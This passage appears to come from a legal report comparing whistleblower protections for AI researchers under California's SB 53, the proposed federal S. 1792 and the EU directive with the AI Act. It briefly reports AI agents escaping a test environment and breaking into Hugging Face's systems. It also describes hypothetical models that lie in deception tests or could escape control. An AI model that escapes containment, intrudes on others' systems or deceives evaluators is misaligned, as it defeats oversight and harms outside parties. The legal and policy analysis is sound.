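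The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to change how OpenAI works. These older laws give the state an advantage over using the Transparency Act, which provides only for a civil penalty and does not forbid careless testing as such. Under that act, the state would have to show that OpenAI had broken a narrower duty, such as the duty to follow its own framework.

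An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address it. No court had ruled on the allegations when the press reported the suit.

Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Section 1102.5 protects an OpenAI employee who does so if she reasonably believes that her information discloses a violation of law. Section 1107.1 also protects her if she is a covered employee and the violation is of the Transparency Act. Neither section would protect a contractor who ran the same tests and came forward.

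Starting 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report of anonymized, combined information about the covered employees' disclosures that his office has reviewed. These reports should make it clearer how many employees have used SB 53 to report a danger or a violation.

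## The federal bills before Congress

SB 53 excludes contractors, does not mention former employees, and protects reports of a danger that breaks no law only if the danger meets a catastrophic threshold. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove all three limits. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. MeriTalk reported that California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would lead a companion bill in the House. Neither bill had become law by 4 December 2026. Members of Congress have since put similar protections into larger bills, one of which would also displace state AI laws, possibly including parts of SB 53.

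### What S. 1792 would protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers reports of "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations". A security vulnerability is any lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An engineer who finds that a visitor could copy a frontier model's weights could report it before any theft occurred, without having to show that a theft would hurt anyone.

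The bill defines two kinds of AI violation. The first is any breach of federal law, including regulations, that is "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. The second is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct she reports fits the definition.

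The bill's federal-law ground is very broad. The bill has no computing threshold, and it defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a worker. Its definition of AI covers most machine learning, except in common products such as word processors. A business could fairly complain that, read literally, the ground could turn a warehouse's unlawful wage practice into an AI violation because the warehouse schedules shifts with machine learning.

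Current and former employees and independent contractors would have protection. They could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also report to a supervisor, or to a colleague they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem, but the list does not include the press.

OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers S. 1792 to California's law because it covers more workers and more kinds of disclosure while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. But the bill has no clause on trade secrets, and it protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. A researcher who gave a regulator the leaked test items would have to rely on the existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity fits well if she is reporting a violation of federal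 law. It may not help her if she is reporting a failure to respond to danger, because the bill calls such a failure an "AI violation" without making it illegal.

### Complaints and remedies

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial, unless her own bad faith had caused the delay. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* points out that Sarbanes-Oxley and the auto-safety laws use the same procedure. The employee would have to show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's decision, as she would under SB 53.

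Under the bill, a researcher who faces retaliation must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue. The bill sends that complaint through the procedures of the airline whistleblower law of 2000, which allows 90 days. The bill's longer time limits apply only to the lawsuit. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of amendments proposed by two nonprofits, give those limits as six years from the retaliation or three years from the discovery of the relevant facts, whichever is later, up to a maximum of ten. A researcher who spent four months negotiating with her former employer before complaining could therefore lose her claim.

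The airline law's procedures would also give her interim relief, which lets an employee keep her position while the case continues. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add such relief, but they overlook that the Labor Department already orders preliminary reinstatement under the airline law if its investigation finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint. An employer's objection does not suspend the order. Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, so there is still a case for clearer wording.

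A whistleblower who won her case under the bill would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including her legal costs and expert witness fees. Sarbanes-Oxley provides back pay but does not double it, and SB 53 does not mention back pay. No contract or company policy could waive her rights under the bill, and no agreement could force her into arbitration or mediation before she sought relief.

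### A "substantial and specific danger"

The danger standard comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal employees but not employees of private AI companies. Gitau and colleagues count three decades of case law on the standard's wording.

One of the main cases involved Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, who lost her job after she told the Washington Post that her force was short of officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway with too few patrols. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the federal appeals court that hears most such cases set out three factors for assessing a danger: how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen, and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify. In 2010 the court accepted that some of her warnings were protected,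 and she won reinstatement the following year.

Sayidali and colleagues are right that the federal standard does not require a catastrophe. Nobody had to show that understaffed patrols would kill more than 50 people in a single incident. The standard also covers harms that SB 53 leaves out. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the example of chatbots whose flattery has encouraged users' delusions and can contribute to mental health crises. An employee with good evidence of such a pattern could probably meet the federal standard. She would almost certainly fail under SB 53, however many people the chatbot had harmed, because that law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover such harm.

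Still, the *Chambers* factors fit a dangerous road better than a frontier model. Many of the harms safety researchers worry about would be severe, but they may be years away and depend on events that experts dispute. The severity helps a report qualify for protection, but the distance and uncertainty count against it. A judge who considers loss of control over AI speculative could rule that a report about it was unprotected, even if the researcher's colleagues took the risk seriously.

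S. 1792 also requires that the report concern a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, a condition that the law for federal employees does not have. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete these words. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and courts could take years to settle the meaning. An employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the employee had no protection. Gitau and colleagues also say that the employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. That overstates the burden, because the employee would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate.

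The condition also creates a timing problem. If a researcher discovers a new danger and tells her manager the same afternoon, nobody has failed to respond yet, because nobody else knew. On a literal reading, her first report would not be protected, and she would gain protection only by reporting again after the manager had ignored her. A court might interpret the condition differently, but Congress could avoid the question by deleting it.

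### Versions A, B and C under S. 1792

In version A, where the managers knew that the published claim was based on a bad test, the researcher would use the federal-law ground. Federal law prohibits deceptive claims to consumers, so she could tell a regulator or a member of Congress that the company was making one. A contractor who had run the tests or a researcher who had since resigned could do the same, though SB 53 would probably protect neither.

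However, the violation must be of federal law. If the company's statement about catastrophic risk broke only California's Transparency Act, reporting it would not qualify for protection. Gitau and colleagues want to add violations of state AI laws, because the states have legislated faster than Congress. They admit that this would bring legal complications, but without it a researcher could have federal protection for reporting almost any federal offence and none for reporting a breach of a state law written for her industry.

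Version B, where the managers honestly think the leak was too small to matter, is a harder case. The researcher could still use the federal-law ground if she reasonably believed the claim was deceptive, since a company can mislead consumers without meaning to. The contamination alone would not meet the danger ground, for the same reason it falls short under SB 53.

She could improve her position by doing more research. Suppose she writes 50 new scenarios and the model lies in 15 of them. She would then have evidence of the behavior itself, and if her managers refused to look at it, she would also have evidence of a failure to respond. Whether the danger is substantial would depend on what people use the model for. Lying to nurses about doses might be a danger to public safety, but lying about which films are worth watching is not.

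In version C, the company uses the model in-house and has published nothing, so it has made no deceptive claim to consumers. In-house use can still endanger outsiders, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen that breakout and warned a government body. They think existing law might not have protected her, whereas S. 1792 protects warnings about specific dangers even when no law has been broken.

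The version C researcher has weaker evidence, because she knows only that a test result in an internal file is unreliable. She can explain how someone outside the company might get hurt if colleagues rely on that result to let the model run code with internet access, but probably not if they use the model to summarize meetings. California's law might serve her better if the company had repeated the result in its confidential summary to the state.

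The bill protects reports about the risk of theft much more readily than reports about poor testing. A researcher who found a model's weights on an unlocked server would be protected for reporting it without showing that anyone had broken the law, that the public was in danger or that the company had responded badly. To be protected for reporting that nobody had properly tested the model, she would have to show either a breach of federal law or a danger that the company had mishandled.

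### Agreements, outside testers and equity

In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues called S. 1792 the strongest of the federal proposals but identified three gaps. All three authors also worked with Gitau on the July amendments, which supply most of the legal detail. All four want Congress to pass the bill.

The bar on waivers would stop a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but the company could still ask employees to sign one. An employee who does not know that the agreement is unenforceable, or does not want to pay a lawyer to find out, may stay silent. Refusing to sign an agreement is also not one of the acts that S. 1792 protects, though OpenAI put Daniel Kokotajlo's equity at risk for doing so. Gitau and colleagues propose making it unlawful to impede or discourage a report, including through a contract that people could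 reasonably read as forbidding one. They took the idea from the SEC rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on in 2024.

Some independent organizations test models before release under unpaid partnerships with developers. Their staff may discover that a developer has published only its favourable results, or has designed a test that was bound to understate the model's capabilities. Gitau and colleagues point out that these testers are neither employees nor contractors of the developer, so the bill would not protect them from the developer.

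S. 1792 would give an employee of an outside testing organization some protection from her own employer. It would forbid employers to punish workers for reporting an AI violation, even if the violation was another company's. If an AI developer demanded that the testing organization dismiss her for going to a regulator, the organization could not lawfully agree. But the developer could cut off the organization's access to its models, which might leave the organization with no work for her. The bill would also not protect her if she raised the problem with the developer's staff, because internal reports count only if she makes them to people at her own employer.

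Congress has corrected this kind of omission before. By 2010, the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a listed company's private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries that year, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) that it also protected employees of a listed company's contractors. For AI, Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone given access to a developer's non-public system under a written agreement with the developer, with or without payment.

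Sayidali and colleagues' other concern is equity, which makes up much of the pay at AI companies. Double back pay may not include shares that an employee would have earned if she had stayed. A California appeals court held in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues think S. 1792 probably lets an employee recover shares she has already earned, and perhaps future ones, but they consider the law too unsettled to rely on.

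They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for an engineer at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity, which leaves roughly $240,000 to $312,000 in cash. If a court doubled only the cash, an engineer who lost a year's work would receive between $480,000 and $624,000 in back pay, or about what she would have earned in an ordinary year. The doubling would do little to deter the company. They propose including equity in the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence defining the taking back of shares as retaliation.

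The July amendments would also protect employees who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. Another proposal concerns foreign workers on visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. A company could be liable for withdrawing a worker's sponsorship, and the government would let the worker stay while her complaint was pending.

Gitau and colleagues would also protect disclosure to the public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. They say letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States, but Chambers spoke to a newspaper, and the law for federal employees can protect disclosures to the press. S. 1792 borrows that law's danger standard but is more restrictive about who can receive a disclosure, which may be wise given the risk of publicizing dangerous capabilities.

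Much of the published criticism of the bill comes from people who want it to go further. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, said on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* podcast that he saw no downside and that, at most, the bill "doesn't go far enough". The breadth of the federal-law ground and the uncertainty over trade secrets seem better reasons for a company to object.

### Other routes through Congress

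S. 1792 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The sponsors then looked for a bill that Congress was more likely to pass.

In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defense bill, S. 4784, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for covering contractors, though S. 1792 already did so. They also thought the defense bill gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. However, the Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of amendments to that bill, each of which "was ordered to lie on the table". A senator could call up such an amendment later,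 but many never get a vote.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had worked for months to find a House Democrat who would support a bill that displaced state AI laws. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the provisions that the draft takes from earlier bipartisan bills. Sayidali and colleagues are less enthusiastic about this version, calling it a step forward only "to an extent".

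Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that eleven bills carrying most of the package had passed the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules for the most powerful models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with four colleagues, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

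The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Saxena's summary of these duties does not include whistleblower protection. If Congress enacted the duties without such protection, a researcher's rights would depend on where she worked. In California, section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported a breach of the FRONTIER Act. In a state without a similar law, she might have no protection. Passing S. 1792 as well would protect her in every state, because it covers reports of violations of federal law related to AI, which would include breaches of the FRONTIER Act.

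### What would happen to state protections

Congress can displace state law on a subject, which is called preemption. S. 1792 has no preemption clause, so it would add to employees' existing rights under state law. The Great American AI Act draft includes a preemption clause.

According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, section 121 of the draft would bar, for three years, state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would leave in place generally applicable state laws, common-law remedies, and rules on how companies deploy or use AI. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning federal rules would replace them.

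The older whistleblower laws should survive. California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the Illinois statute apply to employers in general, and the rule against firing someone in breach of public policy is a common-law remedy. New York and Illinois employees could still report a danger to the public even if no law had been broken.

SB 53's own whistleblower chapter is in more doubt. A company could argue that section 1107.1 applies only to frontier developers and belongs to a statute that specifically regulates AI development. An employee could answer that the section regulates how companies treat their staff, not how they develop AI. Even if she won, the section would protect fewer reports. It covers reports of violations of the Transparency Act, and once federal law had displaced that act, a misleading system card might no longer violate it. She could still report a specific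 danger of catastrophe, but evidence of flawed research usually doesn't establish one.

Section 1102.5 would lose some of its value for the same reason. In version A, the researcher could still rely on general consumer-protection law, which the draft leaves alone. In version B, she would lose the Transparency Act's rule that a claim must be reasonable as well as honest, unless Congress added a similar rule to the federal law. California employees could therefore have weaker protection even if Congress left their whistleblower statute intact.

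Preemption has been unpopular. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The 2026 draft is narrower, but on 16 June more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Trahan defended the draft as establishing "real accountability" for the most powerful systems, in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House, by contrast, was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported.

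By November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would displace only state AI laws that are less stringent than the federal one. SB 53 would have a much better chance of surviving under that rule. Much would depend on whether courts compared whole statutes or single provisions, because a federal law could be stricter than SB 53 about incident reports and still protect whistleblowers less.

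### The position on 4 December 2026

In late September, Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Legal 500 reported the attempt but did not name anyone who objected. The bill was still pending when Legal 500 published its article on 5 November.

The defense bill was also unfinished. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described negotiations over its final text, with much of the attention on controls on chip exports to China after a scandal at Nvidia. They did not mention the whistleblower amendment. In September, Obernolte told an audience that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, and that the pieces of his package could be combined in time for a December floor vote.

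Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so they will control the committees that handle any new version. S. 1792 has had sponsors from both parties from the start, which should make it easier to revive than the preemption compromise. Until Congress passes it or a similar bill, a contractor who learns that a frontier developer's safety test was worthless has no federal protection written specifically for the AI industry.

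## EU whistleblower law and the AI Act

In Europe, contractors, former staff and outside testers already have whistleblower rights that California denies them and Congress has not yet granted. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to forbid retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. This greatly helps researchers in Dublin or Paris, but most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the directive probably does not protect researchers.

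### How the directive came to cover the AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve, and an employee who loses her job normally sues under those national laws. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, the whistleblower directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them.

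Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. On the same day, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained its powers to investigate and fine the providers of those models. Before that date, the Commission warned insiders that they had "no legal protection against retaliation" if they broke a nondisclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Some reports about AI already qualified for protection because they concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security, which the directive has covered from the start.

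AIWI, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, goes further in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), arguing that the AI Act is itself a product-safety law, so the directive covered it from the start. The Commission's warning implies that it did not. The disagreement no longer affects new reports, but AIWI's argument might be the best one available to someone who lost her job in May 2026 for reporting a breach of the Act.

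The duties also start later for older models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A researcher who finds a worthless safety test for one of those models may not yet have a breach to report.

### National lists of covered laws

The directive covers the EU laws listed in its annex. EU legislators amended the directive when they passed the Digital Markets Act and the rules on crypto-assets, but not when they passed the AI Act. They did not amend it in July 2026 either, when the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026) amended the AI Act and two other regulations. Whistleblowers therefore depend on the single sentence in Article 87 of the AI Act.

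That sentence is probably enough in a country whose whistleblower law covers breaches of law in general. It is less certain to be enough in a country whose law lists the specific laws it covers, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private employer. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide to the directive for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, member states had not yet added the AI Act to their whistleblower laws.

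Germany has a list of this kind, which needs regular updating. Forum Verlag's *Aktuelle Gesetzesänderungen* (2025) reports that legislators had to correct a cross-reference in the list in December 2025, when they rewrote the country's cybersecurity rules. In July 2026, Germany passed its law implementing the AI Act. The main part of that law, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), covers supervisory authorities, support for innovation, and fines. A researcher in Germany should check that the whistleblower list names the AI Act before relying on it. If it does not, she would have to fit her report under an existing heading, such as product safety, or persuade a court to interpret the list in light of Article 87.

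Ireland had less to change. Its Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers breaches of legal obligations generally, including those in the AI Act. Koivula and Koch found that Ireland had not designated a public body to receive disclosures about AI. It has since created the AI Office of Ireland, which could receive them. The government announced the office on 30 July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

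### Whom the directive protects, and for what

The directive protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees, and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also covers former staff and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. Protection doesn't depend on whether someone's job includes responsibility for risk, so a training-data engineer who notices that test items have leaked has the same rights as the researcher who designed the test.

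The protection extends to colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and to individuals who help with a report. Where relevant, it also covers organisations that the reporting person owns or works for. This matters for outside testers, whom S. 1792 would leave exposed. If an employee of a testing organisation reported a developer to the authorities and the developer responded by ending the organisation's contract, both the organisation and the employee could object, because the directive lists early termination of a contract for goods or services as an example of retaliation. The organisation would have a harder case if it had been testing the model informally, with no contract to terminate, although the directive prohibits "any form of retaliation".

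A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the "object or the purpose" of the rules. The second part of this definition is unusual and could matter a good deal for research. For example, a company might run twenty versions of a required test and tell the regulator only about the one its model passed. Its lawyers might say that it ran the test and reported a true result. An employee could answer that the law requires the test to find out whether the model is dangerous, and that the company defeated this purpose.

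A whistleblower doesn't need proof, because the directive covers reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to conceal a breach. She must have reasonable grounds to believe, when she reports, that her information is true and falls within the directive's scope. If she does, she stays protected even if an investigation later finds no breach.

### Reporting inside, outside and in public

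Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, assign an impartial person or department to follow it up, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Member states must encourage people to try this channel first if it could deal with the problem and they see no risk of retaliation. But an employee may go straight to a public authority, which has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

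Koivula and Koch expect national authorities to offer the strongest protection and to pass reports to European bodies as needed. Article 6 of the directive, however, gives people who report to an EU body the same protection, under the same conditions, as people who report to a national authority. A researcher in Paris can therefore go directly to the AI Office, which has the relevant expertise.

Going public is much riskier. The directive protects a public disclosure in three situations:

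- she has already reported to an authority, directly or after trying the company, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or stand little chance of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

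These conditions are close to the 2024 open letter's principle on publication after other processes have failed. Koivula and Koch warn that member states have implemented this part of the directive differently, often allowing publication only as a last resort.

The first situation is the most likely to arise with flawed research, and it depends on what counts as appropriate action. Suppose a researcher reports a contaminated test to the AI Office on 1 September, and by early December she has learned only that officials are discussing the matter with the company. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with such talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". A court might well consider them appropriate action. If she had gone to a newspaper in the meantime, she would then have lost her protection unless one of the other two situations applied.

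She may also worry that the AI Office has too few people to look into her report. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Slow work by a small team does not closely resemble the directive's examples of hopeless cases, which involve collusion and hidden evidence. Waiting for the deadline would be safer.

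### Proof, secrecy and contracts

Under SB 53, an employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. Under the directive, she only has to prove that she made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". If an employee lost her job in a round of layoffs two months after reporting a contaminated test, for example, she would not need evidence such as a manager's angry message about her report. The employer would have to produce the layoff criteria and show that it had applied them to her properly.

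The rules on secrecy are more generous too. Article 21 of the European Union's directive frees her from liability for breach of contract, breach of secrecy or disclosure of trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Koivula and Koch add that disclosing a trade secret must serve the public interest, but Article 21 contains no separate public-interest test. Under the necessity condition, she could hand over the leaked test items and the matching training records, since nobody can confirm the leak without both, but she could not safely copy the whole training set.

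A whistleblower is not liable for acquiring the material she reports unless the acquisition was a crime in its own right, such as hacking into a colleague's account. Authorities that receive trade secrets may use them only as far as proper follow-up requires, which partly addresses the concern that reporting will expose technical secrets to competitors.

No agreement can waive these rights, including an arbitration agreement signed before a dispute. Member states must also penalise companies that hinder reporting or bring vexatious lawsuits against people who report. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements would have conflicted with both rules if the company had used them against a former employee in Europe who reported a breach covered by the directive. People who knowingly report false information also face penalties.

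The directive requires full compensation for damage, in accordance with national law, and lists financial loss as an example of retaliation. An employee therefore has a good argument for recovering lost shares, though the details depend on the country. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 report in which the Commission found that several states needed to improve both the range of breaches their laws covered and their measures against retaliation.

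### Which duties flawed research can breach

The AI Act's most demanding rules for models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The version adopted in 2024 presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Unlike SB 53, the Act sets no minimum level of casualties or damage for these risks.

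Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The evaluation must follow standardised protocols, use state-of-the-art tools, and include documented adversarial testing (red-teaming).

Article 55 of the AI Act makes bad research a legal problem more directly than California's SB 53 does. It regulates the tests themselves, whereas SB 53 regulates what a developer says about its tests and whether it keeps the promises in its own framework. A developer that had published and promised nothing would still breach Article 55 if it evaluated a model with a test that no competent researcher would accept.

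The Act does not define "state of the art", but a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives some detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Code requires evaluations of high scientific and technical rigour, with valid, reproducible results. A score does not meet the validity requirement if it partly measures whether the model has seen the questions before.

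Signatories also agree to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report explains how they assessed the systemic risks, gives the results, justifies the decision to go ahead and includes random samples of the inputs and outputs from the evaluations. An official who read a few of these samples might notice that an AI grader had marked evasive answers as honest, but could not tell that the test items had leaked into the training data, because an honest answer and a memorised one look the same. To detect the leak, the AI Office would need the training data or an insider.

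The Code's signs of a healthy risk culture include the company telling its staff about its whistleblower protection policy every year and making the policy easy to find. Another sign is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. This second sign is broader than the directive because it covers risks as well as breaches. But it is only an example of how a signatory can show a good culture, and it gives an employee no right to sue.

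Providers can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with Article 55 of the Act. A company that departs from the Code must demonstrate compliance some other way, but it does not automatically breach the Act. A researcher would therefore be wise to describe the problem in her report as a breach of Article 55 and cite the Code as evidence of what a sound evaluation involves.

### Danger that breaches no rule

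The directive exists to help enforce EU law, so it protects a report only if the report concerns a rule that someone has broken, will probably break, or has got around. Like California's section 1102.5, it therefore does not protect reports of dangers that legislators have not yet addressed.

This gap is narrower for the largest models, because Article 55 requires their providers to mitigate systemic risks, which makes failing to address many dangers a breach. For example, a provider breaches this duty if it knows that its model gives useful help with a biological weapon and does nothing. A European employee could point to that duty, while an American employee with the same facts might have to show that the danger was specific and substantial.

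The gap is wider for smaller models. Suppose a start-up's model falls below the systemic-risk class but gives alarmingly good advice on growing a pathogen. Article 55 does not require the start-up to test for this, and an employee who warned the authorities would need to find another EU rule that the company had broken to be protected. The directive allows member states to protect more than it requires. Ireland's 2014 Act, for example, also covers reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law.

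### Versions A, B and C under EU law

Suppose the researcher in the hypothetical case works in Dublin, and the deception test is part of her company's assessment of whether a systemic-risk model could escape human control. In versions A and B, the company put the model on the EU market in 2026.

In version A, where the managers knew about the flaws, the directive clearly protects her. An evaluation the company knows is worthless cannot satisfy Article 55. If the company told its customers that the model does not deceive them, it has probably also breached consumer law. Her evidence that the managers knew is also reportable, since it may show an attempt to conceal the breach.

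The company might make things worse by repeating the claim to the regulator. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq says that some of the requests concerned model safety and independent external evaluations, and that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. An employee who sees the deception result in a draft answer can report a second breach, which is much easier to prove than a poor evaluation.

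In version B, where the managers honestly thought the leak was too small to matter, she is better off than she would be in California. Article 55 requires the evaluation to meet the standard, and it has no exception like SB 53's for good faith and reasonableness. The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent breaches, so the managers' care and honesty might spare the company a fine, but her protection does not depend on a fine.

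She still needs reasonable grounds. As in California, her case is strong if most of the test items had leaked and nobody had rerun the test. It is weak if only a few had leaked and she knew that the score was the same without them. The agents' unsupervised work is harder to assess, because Article 55 has no rule on how many automated grades a person must check. The company could argue that everyone in the industry now works this way, and in 2026 that might fairly describe the state of the art.

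Version C, where the company uses the model only in-house and has published nothing, is the hardest case. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks arising only from internal use. The AI Act supports both sides. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A company could argue that its in-house model has never reached that point.

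The researcher could reply that a model her colleagues use every day is no longer in development. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts some models that companies use purely for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. A recital cannot override an article, so a court might find that no breach occurred. She could still win her retaliation claim if the court accepted that her reading of the Act was reasonable. Her case would be stronger if the company had also cited the test result to the AI Office in support of a model it does sell.

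### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, on 24 November 2025, eight months before Article 87 took effect. It is open to people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can report in any EU language and attach documents.

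A researcher can use the tool without giving her name, and she can stay anonymous while answering officials' questions through the secure inbox it creates. This is valuable for technical reports because the first account of a contaminated test will rarely contain everything an investigator needs. An official might ask which version of the training data she checked, or how closely an item had to match before she counted it as leaked.

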